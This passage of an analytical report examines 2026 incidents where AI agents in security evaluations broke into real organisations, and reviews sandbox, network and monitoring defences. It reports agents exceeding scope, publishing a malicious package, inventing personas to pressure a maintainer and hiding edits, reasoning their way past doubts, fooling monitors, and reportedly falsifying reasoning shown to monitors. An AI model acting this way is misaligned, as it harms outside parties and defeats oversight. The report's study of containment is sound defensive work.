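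OpenAI had trained its internal model in the opposite direction, to persist and to collaborate with other agents. That model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. We can't infer from this how much more prone to intruding it was than GPT-5.6 Sol, because the share also depends on how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched.

Training had also rewarded the model for getting around obstacles. OpenAI tries to fix broken tasks, but some remain in a large training run. In one broken task, an agent had to set a social media post to a particular time, but the page had no way to do this. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser had administrator rights, and used them to change the time. OpenAI says the model received a positive reward in cases like this, and its later review found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind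 the model. A model with that history may treat a blocked route as an ordinary part of the problem.

The agents broke the test's instruction to use only the assigned flaw. They lacked the product's usual safeguards and its fuller instructions about staying within bounds. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the software and instructions it uses in its products could make the same kind of intrusion more than 100 times rarer. The figure comes from a test the company designed itself, but such a large difference would be hard to explain if an impossible task were enough by itself to cause the intrusion.

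People have called these agents "rogue". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the word fits if it means behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not if it means the model had developed malicious goals of its own. The published evidence supports that distinction. The agents were trying to pass a test and help one another pass it, and they broke into another company to try to improve their chances.

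## Incidents in which the way out was already open

In 2024 OpenAI gave its o1 model a capture-the-flag exercise in which it had to attack a program in another container, but that container had failed to start. According to the safety document OpenAI published with the model, o1 searched the network for its target and instead found the service that manages containers on the host, which the testers had left reachable by mistake. o1 tried to repair the exercise and couldn't, so it used the service to start a new copy of the target container in a way that displayed the flag.

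The testers had assumed that o1 could contact only its target, but a wrong setting let it reach another service. o1 used that service only to get the flag, and the effects stayed on OpenAI's own test machine. OpenAI called the behaviour benign, but pointed out that the model had responded to an impossible task by acquiring access that nobody meant it to have. In 2026, several agents did much the same in tests that left a path open to the internet, and they reached systems that belonged to other people.

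### Anthropic's review of its old tests

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic began to search its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have obtained internet access. In six runs, a model had broken into the systems of a real organisation. Four of the six involved the same company, so Anthropic counts three incidents. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

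All six runs took place in test environments from Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's prompt told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the test machines were connected because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company knew about the connection until the review. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag.

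These cases count as escapes by misconfiguration, but Anthropic found no sign that any of the models deliberately tried to get out of the test environment. The models used a connection that was already there and got into the outside systems with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

### What the models did when their targets looked real

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name in the chat application of a fictional company. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without success. It then found a real company with nearly the same name and attacked it instead, downloading users' data and deleting an account. In all four runs the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped because of that. In two of them it argued that the real company must be part of the exercise.

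Claude Mythos 5 found a document with instructions for a fictional company's staff to install a software package from PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. No such package existed, so the model decided to publish a malicious one under that name. Early on, it wrote that this would be a real-world attack if the internet were real, and "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, which it took as proof that somebody had staged the environment.

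The package was public for about an hour, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. Mythos 5 took the systems for scripted characters in the exercise. One system leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into the database of the company that owned it.

The third model, which Anthropic uses internally for research, lost its target when the test system shut the machine down after 24 hours. It used about 50,000 tokens examining whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was reaching a complete replica. It then assumed neighbouring machines were other contestants' targets and broke into them. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

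In July Anthropic saw some hope in this, because the oldest of the three models had carried on and the newest had stopped, but it warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which Anthropic published in September, supports that warning. When researchers replayed the internal model's run from the point where it had stopped, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. If each block of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have a 1 − 0.945²⁰, or about 68%, chance of stopping within 200 actions. If the same reasoning kept leading it to carry on, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

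The September assessment adds a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 cut itself off from its target by giving the target an address that another machine already used. The model tried to quit because the task was now impossible, but a fault in the harness made the quit command fail. It tried to quit seven more times during the run. Meanwhile, it found the open connection, got into a stranger's machine and read one person's private information.

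An agent with an impossible task and no way to quit is in much the same position as OpenAI's agents were in July. The internal model would probably have quit too if it had been given a way to. When Anthropic replayed its run with instructions that let it end a broken task without penalty, the model quit every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

*Meta becomes the third AI giant in two weeks* (TechSpot) reports that Irregular was also running the test in which a Meta model, Muse Spark 1.1, broke into another organisation. Meta disclosed the incident on 5 August. *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026) attributes the model's internet access to a mistake by the evaluation partner. Meta said the model "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service", as quoted in *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (Deccan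 Chronicle, 2026). So the model already had a way out, but it still needed a flaw to get into someone else's system.

CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* counts this as the third such case in a few weeks, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The three cases are not fully independent, because Anthropic and Meta had hired the same evaluator. A mistake in one evaluator's network can expose every company whose models it tests.

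### An operational failure or a failure of judgement

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. There is a good case for this view. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access and had given them a computer to attack. Security exercises often include realistic details, so a target's looking real isn't clear evidence that it is real. No model pursued anything except its flag, and none of the incidents would have happened if somebody had closed the internet connection.

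By September the company had partly changed its mind. It regretted inferring what the models believed from what they wrote, and now thinks biased reasoning and recklessness contributed. Most of the evidence concerns Mythos 5.

Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to be from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated only three outputs, or about 1%, as signs of the real internet. This gap somewhat exaggerates the bias, because the copies had not read Anthropic's assurance that there was no internet access, and it was reasonable to give that assurance some weight.

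In another experiment, the researchers restarted the run just before Mythos 5 committed to the malicious package and added signs that the registry was real. The model then acknowledged that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of them, the same share as before. If the mistaken belief that the target wasn't real had been driving the attack, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common.

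When the researchers added a line stating that the machine at the other end was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated registry instead. It seems to have taken any remaining doubt about whether the machine was live as permission to upload.

The model also became harder to stop as it went on. A reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope stopped it in 90% of replays when given immediately before its next turn, but in only 40% when the model had taken three turns since the reminder. The researchers also paused the original run at many points to ask whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Soon after it had settled on its plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By the time it published the package, almost none did, even though it had encountered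 far more of the real internet. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was carrying on, it lowered its estimate to at most 2%, though it had received no new information.

None of this proves that Mythos 5 knew the truth and hid it. Anthropic also used tools meant to read a model's internal state, and these showed only weak signs of unspoken doubt.

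Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It knew that the company was real but assumed that it had permission, so checking only whether agents can tell a simulation from reality would miss this problem. In replays of its run, it went on to interact with the company's system about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record that showed a business several years old barely changed the rate (67%). A notice on the system that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining interactions read data without changing anything. A firm note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

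The open connection let all these models reach strangers' computers, and it is the easier of the two faults to repair. It doesn't explain why a model would go on attacking a company it had recognised as real.

### The UK test, where internet access was deliberate

While Anthropic was reviewing its records, UK AISI was running a test in which it had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a security challenge on simulated networks.

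On 28 July the institute's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They stopped all the runs within about an hour. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents had acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two in a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) agrees with the total and reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

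In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

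One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. OpenAI's agents had used their message board in a similar way.

UK AISI stresses that this was not a sandbox escape. The agents didn't try to break out of their virtual machines or attack the institute's own systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes its own incidents, where the connection was a mistake, from this one, where it was deliberate. The agents went beyond what the testers had authorised them to attack. As with the notes on OpenAI's package server, they used their existing access for a purpose nobody intended.

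The scope was not very clear, though, because UK AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. It had assumed that models with alignment training wouldn't need to be told. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the task's limits. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because some agents did the same when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

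In October the institute published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study of the attack on the software project. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long run the harness periodically replaces the record with a summary and lets the model continue from there. The original summaries had called real people "personas", so the mistake carried over to every later stage. The researchers replaced such words with neutral ones, added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue against simulated websites.

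After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section to the summary headed with an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. In Anthropic's experiment, a single plain statement was enough to divert the model. One possible reason is that Anthropic put the statement in the latest output, whereas here it was part of a long summary and the agent had been targeting the maintainer for some time.

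Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers now have such files. In about a third, it argued that the exercise must have a solution and that the maintainer must therefore be part of the exercise, which assumes what it set out to show. Every bad argument the researchers found favoured carrying on. They call this motivated reasoning and hypothesise that training had rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they had no access to the training data.

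The problem affects models from more than one company. In 100 simulated scenarios, six of the eight models tested tried at least once to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because 89% of its runs included a correct statement that the results it was seeing were made up. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite Google's disclosure in September that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems.

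### Why the incident rates can't be compared

Anthropic's July review found 6 incident runs in 141,006, or about 4 in 100,000. UK AISI found 10 in 122, or about 8%, which is almost 2,000 times as high. This difference doesn't mean that the British test was 2,000 times as dangerous, or that Claude models behaved that much better in Anthropic's runs.

The two totals include very different runs. Anthropic's covers every run in which a model could have obtained internet access, and presumably many of those models either never found a connection or solved their task without one. UK AISI's agents all had a connection and were all working on a hard challenge. A more useful figure would be how often an agent goes too far when the way out is open and its assigned route has failed. Anthropic hasn't published the number of such runs. For illustration, if there were 600, the rate would be 1%.

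The two organisations also counted different things. Anthropic counted runs in which a model got into a real organisation's systems, while UK AISI counted any action beyond the scope of the test, successful or not. UK AISI's most serious cases were failed attempts.

The runs were also not independent of one another. Four of Anthropic's six were of the same exercise, whose fictional company happened to have the same name as a real one, and some of UK AISI's agents used accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

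The 8% is also an average over models that behaved very differently:

| Model in the UK test | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence about any one of the five models. If they had equal shares of the runs, each had about nine. A model with the same incident rate as Mythos 5 would get through nine independent runs without an incident about 12% of the time (0.79⁹).

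Even deliberate experiments have produced different rates. Anthropic ran its own simulation of these incidents and counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or planting malicious code. Järviniemi and colleagues counted only attempts to deliver malicious code.

| Model | UK AISI's simulation | Anthropic's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
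| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

For Mythos 5.1 the two figures differ by a factor of about 100. Anthropic's broader definition must account for part of the gap, and Anthropic also says that the AI system running its scenarios tries to provoke bad behaviour. Mythos 5 ranked well ahead of the other three models in both simulations, and that ranking is more reliable than any single percentage.

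It is less certain whether the newer models have really improved, because a model that suspects its alignment is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. The newer models suspected such a test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of its runs.

### What a search of old records misses

Anthropic's total of six runs rose to seven in August, when staff gathering records for METR came across a set of runs that also had internet access and that the July search had missed. The set included the January incident. The company then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The result is reassuring about break-ins on that scale, but it doesn't show how many milder cases there were.

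A model used to search the records may also accept the agent's excuses. When Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions, because it accepted the agent's reasoning that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. The same monitor caught the internal model's break-in, but probably only because that model had itself mentioned the harm. Anthropic used a different tool for its search, but that search also had a Claude model read the same kind of material.

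UK AISI found its incident through unusual traffic, so it might have missed an agent that did similar things over an ordinary connection. The institute has since reviewed about 40,000 older records containing nearly four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

Each organisation can search only its own records. Inside the real company's system, Opus 4.7 found user accounts whose names suggested a capture-the-flag exercise, and Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had created them. The accounts may have come from the other three runs of the same test. If they didn't, somebody else's agents had already been there, and searching Anthropic's records would not have found those runs.

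## Evidence on which defences hold

Every sandbox in these incidents had defences that somebody trusted. When judging a defence, it helps to know which of the agent's points of contact the defence removes, which it leaves, and whether anyone except its maker has attacked it. Few of the defences that companies and governments now recommend have been publicly tested by outside attackers.

### Containers, gVisor and Firecracker

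An ordinary container hides other programs' files and processes, but the host's kernel still answers every system call. gVisor, the substitute kernel that Anthropic uses in its chat product, puts a component called the Sentry between the confined program and the host's kernel. The Sentry intercepts the program's system calls and responds as a kernel would. It is an ordinary program with limited permissions, and it makes a smaller set of requests to the host's kernel when it needs a real resource, such as data from a disk. To escape, an agent would usually need one flaw to take over the Sentry and another in the part of the host's kernel that the Sentry can still reach.

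Firecracker runs each sandbox as a microVM with its own real kernel. It simulates only a handful of devices, with no display or floppy drive, which rules out flaws in those devices, such as VENOM. An attacker can still attack the hypervisor's core, where Januscape was, and the host's code for handling network packets, where PwnEscape was.

| Sandbox | What it removes | What it leaves | Public tests with agents |
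|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | Access to other programs' files and processes | The host's whole kernel | Many escapes, all from containers with a known weakness |
| gVisor | Most direct requests to the host's kernel | The Sentry and the requests it passes on | Apparently none |
| Firecracker | The shared kernel and most simulated devices | The hypervisor's core, a few devices, the host's networking code | One agent crashed the host but did not escape |

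The stronger designs add less overhead than one might expect. Prediction Guard, an AI vendor, says Firecracker starts in about an eighth of a second and uses about 5 MB of memory per sandbox. The company ranks gVisor between Docker and a virtual machine for strength, and warns that gVisor slows down programs that read and write a lot of data.

MicroVMs also have a less obvious drawback for operators who rent their servers. A rented server is often a virtual machine already, and running microVMs inside it requires nested virtualization, the feature that Januscape and Yomtov's flaw depended on. A customer who wants a stronger sandbox may therefore need the cloud company to accept weaker isolation around the rented server.

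All three designs at least cover every program the agent starts, unlike rules inside the agent's own software. NVIDIA's security testers point out that such rules can check a command before it runs but can't monitor it once it starts another program, and that attackers often use a permitted tool to call a forbidden one.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agents in August 2026. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, it recommends that agents always run in a sandbox, and it grades isolation on four levels, from an agent running beside other work with no isolation to one running on dedicated hardware. The NCSC advises organisations to decide how much autonomy the agent needs and how much risk they will accept before they choose their controls. For especially risky work, it considers a disconnected environment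 with tools downloaded in advance the most robust choice.

Marchand and colleagues gave milder advice about containers than their results might suggest. Edera's *Container Escape Benchmark*, a company's account of its own test, quotes them as telling operators to consider stronger isolation but judging correctly configured, up-to-date containers appropriate for the models of the time. That judgement looks out of date for the strongest agents, because an agent has since found new flaws in virtual machine software, and the kernel that a container exposes is a much larger target than that software.

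Trail of Bits, which ran that test, concluded that an ordinary virtual machine isn't enough either. The security writer Bruce Schneier quoted the conclusion under the words "It won't work" in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026), which also repeats the warning that even a display adds something to attack. "It won't work" is too strong as a general verdict, because the agent never got out of Firecracker and its hardest escape took about 12 hours, long enough for an operator who is watching to notice.

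### Edera's test of its own product

The only direct comparison with containers on the same set of weaknesses comes from Edera, which sells the product that did well. Its "zones" are lightweight virtual machines, each with its own kernel, on a hypervisor based on Xen. Edera's staff switched on every setting that weakens isolation and assessed the zones against the 18 scenarios in SandboxEscapeBench. They tried 14 on a live system and judged the other four from the design, because those need a kernel version or a component that zones don't have. They report that the zones blocked 16 of the 18 outright.

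Edera classes one of the remaining two, a kernel attack, as mitigated, presumably meaning that the attack can still damage the zone's kernel but can't reach the host's. The other one worked, because in that scenario the operator has shared the host's whole disk with the sandbox, and Edera's staff could read and change the host's files from inside the zone. Edera reasonably regards this as the operator's mistake, but the "zero escapes" in its headline therefore applies only to customers who don't share host folders. A coding agent normally needs at least one shared folder, though sharing a project folder is much less dangerous than sharing a whole disk.

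The result is believable but not very informative. All 18 weaknesses are container weaknesses, so a product that replaces the container ought to block most of them, as any competent virtual machine would. Escaping a zone would probably require a flaw in Xen or in Edera's own code, and the benchmark includes no such flaws. Edera also claims in its heading that language models escaped Docker 18 times, but 18 is the number of scenarios, and the two models it names solved only about half of them.

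Edera's second test is better evidence. Its staff gave Claude Opus 4.6 administrator rights in a zone, the design documents and several days to retrieve a flag from the host, and they answered all its questions. They ruled out only shared host folders. The model worked through the hypervisor's interfaces and reported that nothing had succeeded. But Opus 4.6 is a fairly weak attacker by the standards of late 2026, and no outside group seems to have repeated either test. The nearest independent evidence is Trail of Bits' work on other virtual machines.

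### Closing the network

Isolating the host more strongly doesn't limit which other computers an agent can contact. Denial by default does this by refusing every network connection that the operator hasn't listed. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI removed the package server from its research agents' environment and at first denied them all outbound access. It plans to add two separate layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one in the wider group of machines, with settings that a compromised program can't alter. These changes are good evidence of what OpenAI found missing, since one supporting service had been enough to get round the old network block.

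The first sign of whether the new arrangement works was discouraging. In September an OpenAI agent contacted a chatbot outside the company through DNS, the directory service that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nearly every network provides DNS, so people easily forget to count it as a way out. The cryptographer Matthew Green describes the case in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) and adds that OpenAI paused further training runs of the model. The contact was caught, but it is unclear whether the agent's sandbox already had all the new controls.

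Before a run, an operator can look for forgotten routes out of the sandbox by trying every way out from inside it. This would probably have exposed the mistake at Irregular, the evaluator whose supposedly offline tests were connected to the internet. OpenAI has disclosed that such a mistake also affected tests of its models. The check takes little effort and works well against misconfigurations, but it can't find a flaw that nobody knows about. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before July, and the agents still got out through unknown flaws in the package server.

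The check also goes out of date. OpenAI warns that several unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open a gap, and it is building tools that use its own models to regularly attack its sandboxes.

Closing the network can itself provoke an agent to try to break out, as happened when it made OpenAI's spreadsheet task impossible. Operators who remove a connection should therefore check that the tasks are still solvable and give the agent a way to stop when they aren't. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely.

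### Two walls that fail together

OpenAI's main security lesson from the incident is that each objective needs several overlapping controls that don't depend on one another. Suppose a sandbox has two walls, and each fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both walls fail together once in 10,000 attempts (1/100 × 1/100).

Now suppose both walls accept the same password, and an agent gets it once in 200 attempts. Each wall also has its own flaws, which bring its total failure rate to the same 1 in 100. Whenever the agent gets the password, both walls fail.

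| | Independent walls | Walls with a shared password |
|---|---|---|
| One particular wall fails | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Both walls fail | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 200 |
| Chance of at least one escape in 1,000 separate attempts | About 10% | Over 99% |

The shared password makes an escape about 50 times as likely. Testing the walls one at a time would not reveal this, because each still fails once in 100 attempts. To detect it, a tester has to attack the whole sandbox or list everything the walls have in common.

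OpenAI's package server was one such shared part, because the network block and the separation between agents both depended on it. The shared credential gave every agent the same starting point for taking over the server.

Defences can also fail together even if they share no components. An agent that has broken through the first defence is probably more capable or persistent than average, so it is more likely to break through the second. Separate defences may also depend on the same people, as when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all relied on Irregular's settings.

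Giving each run its own credential means that runs share one fewer component. Turner reports that the NCSC recommends a separate identity for every agent, with only the permissions its task requires and the shortest workable lifetime. If an agent misuses its access, staff can see which one did it and cancel only that credential. A proxy can also add the credential to a request after the request leaves the sandbox, so the agent never holds the credential.

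Separate credentials would not have prevented OpenAI's second message board, because the agents still shared a server. The NCSC's advice would partly close this gap. It recommends separating the place where the agent runs from its supporting services and from the model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

Removing a service is cruder and easier to verify, since an agent can't exploit a server that isn't there. It is also the defence best supported by the record of virtual machine escapes. But someone then has to guess which packages an agent might need and install them in advance, and will sometimes guess wrong.

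### Alerts that stop a run

If a sandbox fails, an operator can still limit the damage by noticing in time. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but they weren't running on the July tests. OpenAI now requires them for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alarm is false. In June, by contrast, staff had investigated an alert and let the run continue.

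An hour is a fast response for people, but agents can do a lot in that time. According to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, agents obtained an administrator's credential at 20:15 on 26 June and had created two administrator accounts by 20:37. A response that took the full hour allowed by the new rules would have come too late to prevent that, but early enough to protect Hugging Face, where the attack lasted for days. OpenAI is working on ending tests automatically when staff don't respond.

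OpenAI also calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch the next incident, because OpenAI improved it using what it learned from this one. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can also take claims in it as true, as Anthropic's did with Mythos 5's claim that everything was simulated.

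An alert is useless if nobody can stop the agent. Turner reports that the NCSC warns that stopping an agent may take more than ending its process, and that operators should be able to cut its network access and its link to the model. The NCSC also suggests that organisations begin with experiments in office hours, when more people can intervene. Australian government guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments*, tells testers to rehearse emergency shutdowns. Rehearsals might have shortened OpenAI's delay on 19 July.

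OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had different incidents, but all three concluded that they needed to watch their agents more closely. AISI paused its riskiest tests, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists three changes it made before resuming most of its work around the start of October: tighter control of internet access, real-time monitoring, and redesigned tests. Anthropic, like OpenAI, paused some tests while it added monitoring and other safeguards (Fortune, 2026). None of the three has published an outside test of whether the new monitoring would catch an agent that tried to avoid it.

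### What safer tests can't measure

Tests with fewer connections are safer, but they capture less of what an agent can do. That is why AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters, which it describes as common practice. A real attacker can look up manuals and download tools. An agent that can't may fail a task it would otherwise manage, so its score is only a lower limit on its ability. A company reassured by a low score from such a test may release the model with too few safeguards.

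*Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) cites security experts who say the most capable models may need test environments with no outside connection. The NCSC's highest level of network isolation likewise has no external access, and the model is hosted on site. A company can isolate its own models this way, but outside evaluators usually reach a commercial model through its maker's servers. Complete disconnection could therefore prevent outsiders from testing the most capable models, unless companies give evaluators the weights or let them work on company premises.

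One compromise is a service that fetches web pages for the agent. OpenAI's technical report describes how agents used such a service in May to store files on Hugging Face and set up a relay there. This disproved the assumption that a service meant for reading pages couldn't be used to send anything out. OpenAI still allows a cached internet service for high-risk tasks that need it, under tighter controls.

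Another compromise is to copy useful websites into the sandbox in advance. This is safer, but the copies go out of date and leave out anything nobody foresaw needing. They may also make agents more likely to assume every website is part of the exercise, which is how Mythos 5 justified attacking a real one. It therefore seems sensible to run tasks offline first and keep supervised internet access for the few where it would probably change the result.

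In August, OpenAI reported that the precautions had also caused significant costs and delays to its research. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

### Reports from inside the companies

In November 2026 Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources, who said the models had become difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. They also described the most advanced models hiding their reasoning or writing a false version of it for the monitors. If they are right, this weakens monitoring, the defence OpenAI has expanded most since July.

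The report has so many sources that the worry is probably widespread, and some of those sources have direct knowledge of the models. The report is harder to use as evidence about sandboxes, because the sources are anonymous and "contain or control" could cover a model that breaks out of a virtual machine, one that deceives its monitor or one that ignores instructions, each of which would need a different fix.

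An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to add more security. Neither company disputed in its reply that the models are hard to contain.

Some people inside and outside the companies want to keep future models for internal use only. That would stop outsiders from misusing them, but Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." That restriction wouldn't have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which came mostly from a model that OpenAI never intended to release.
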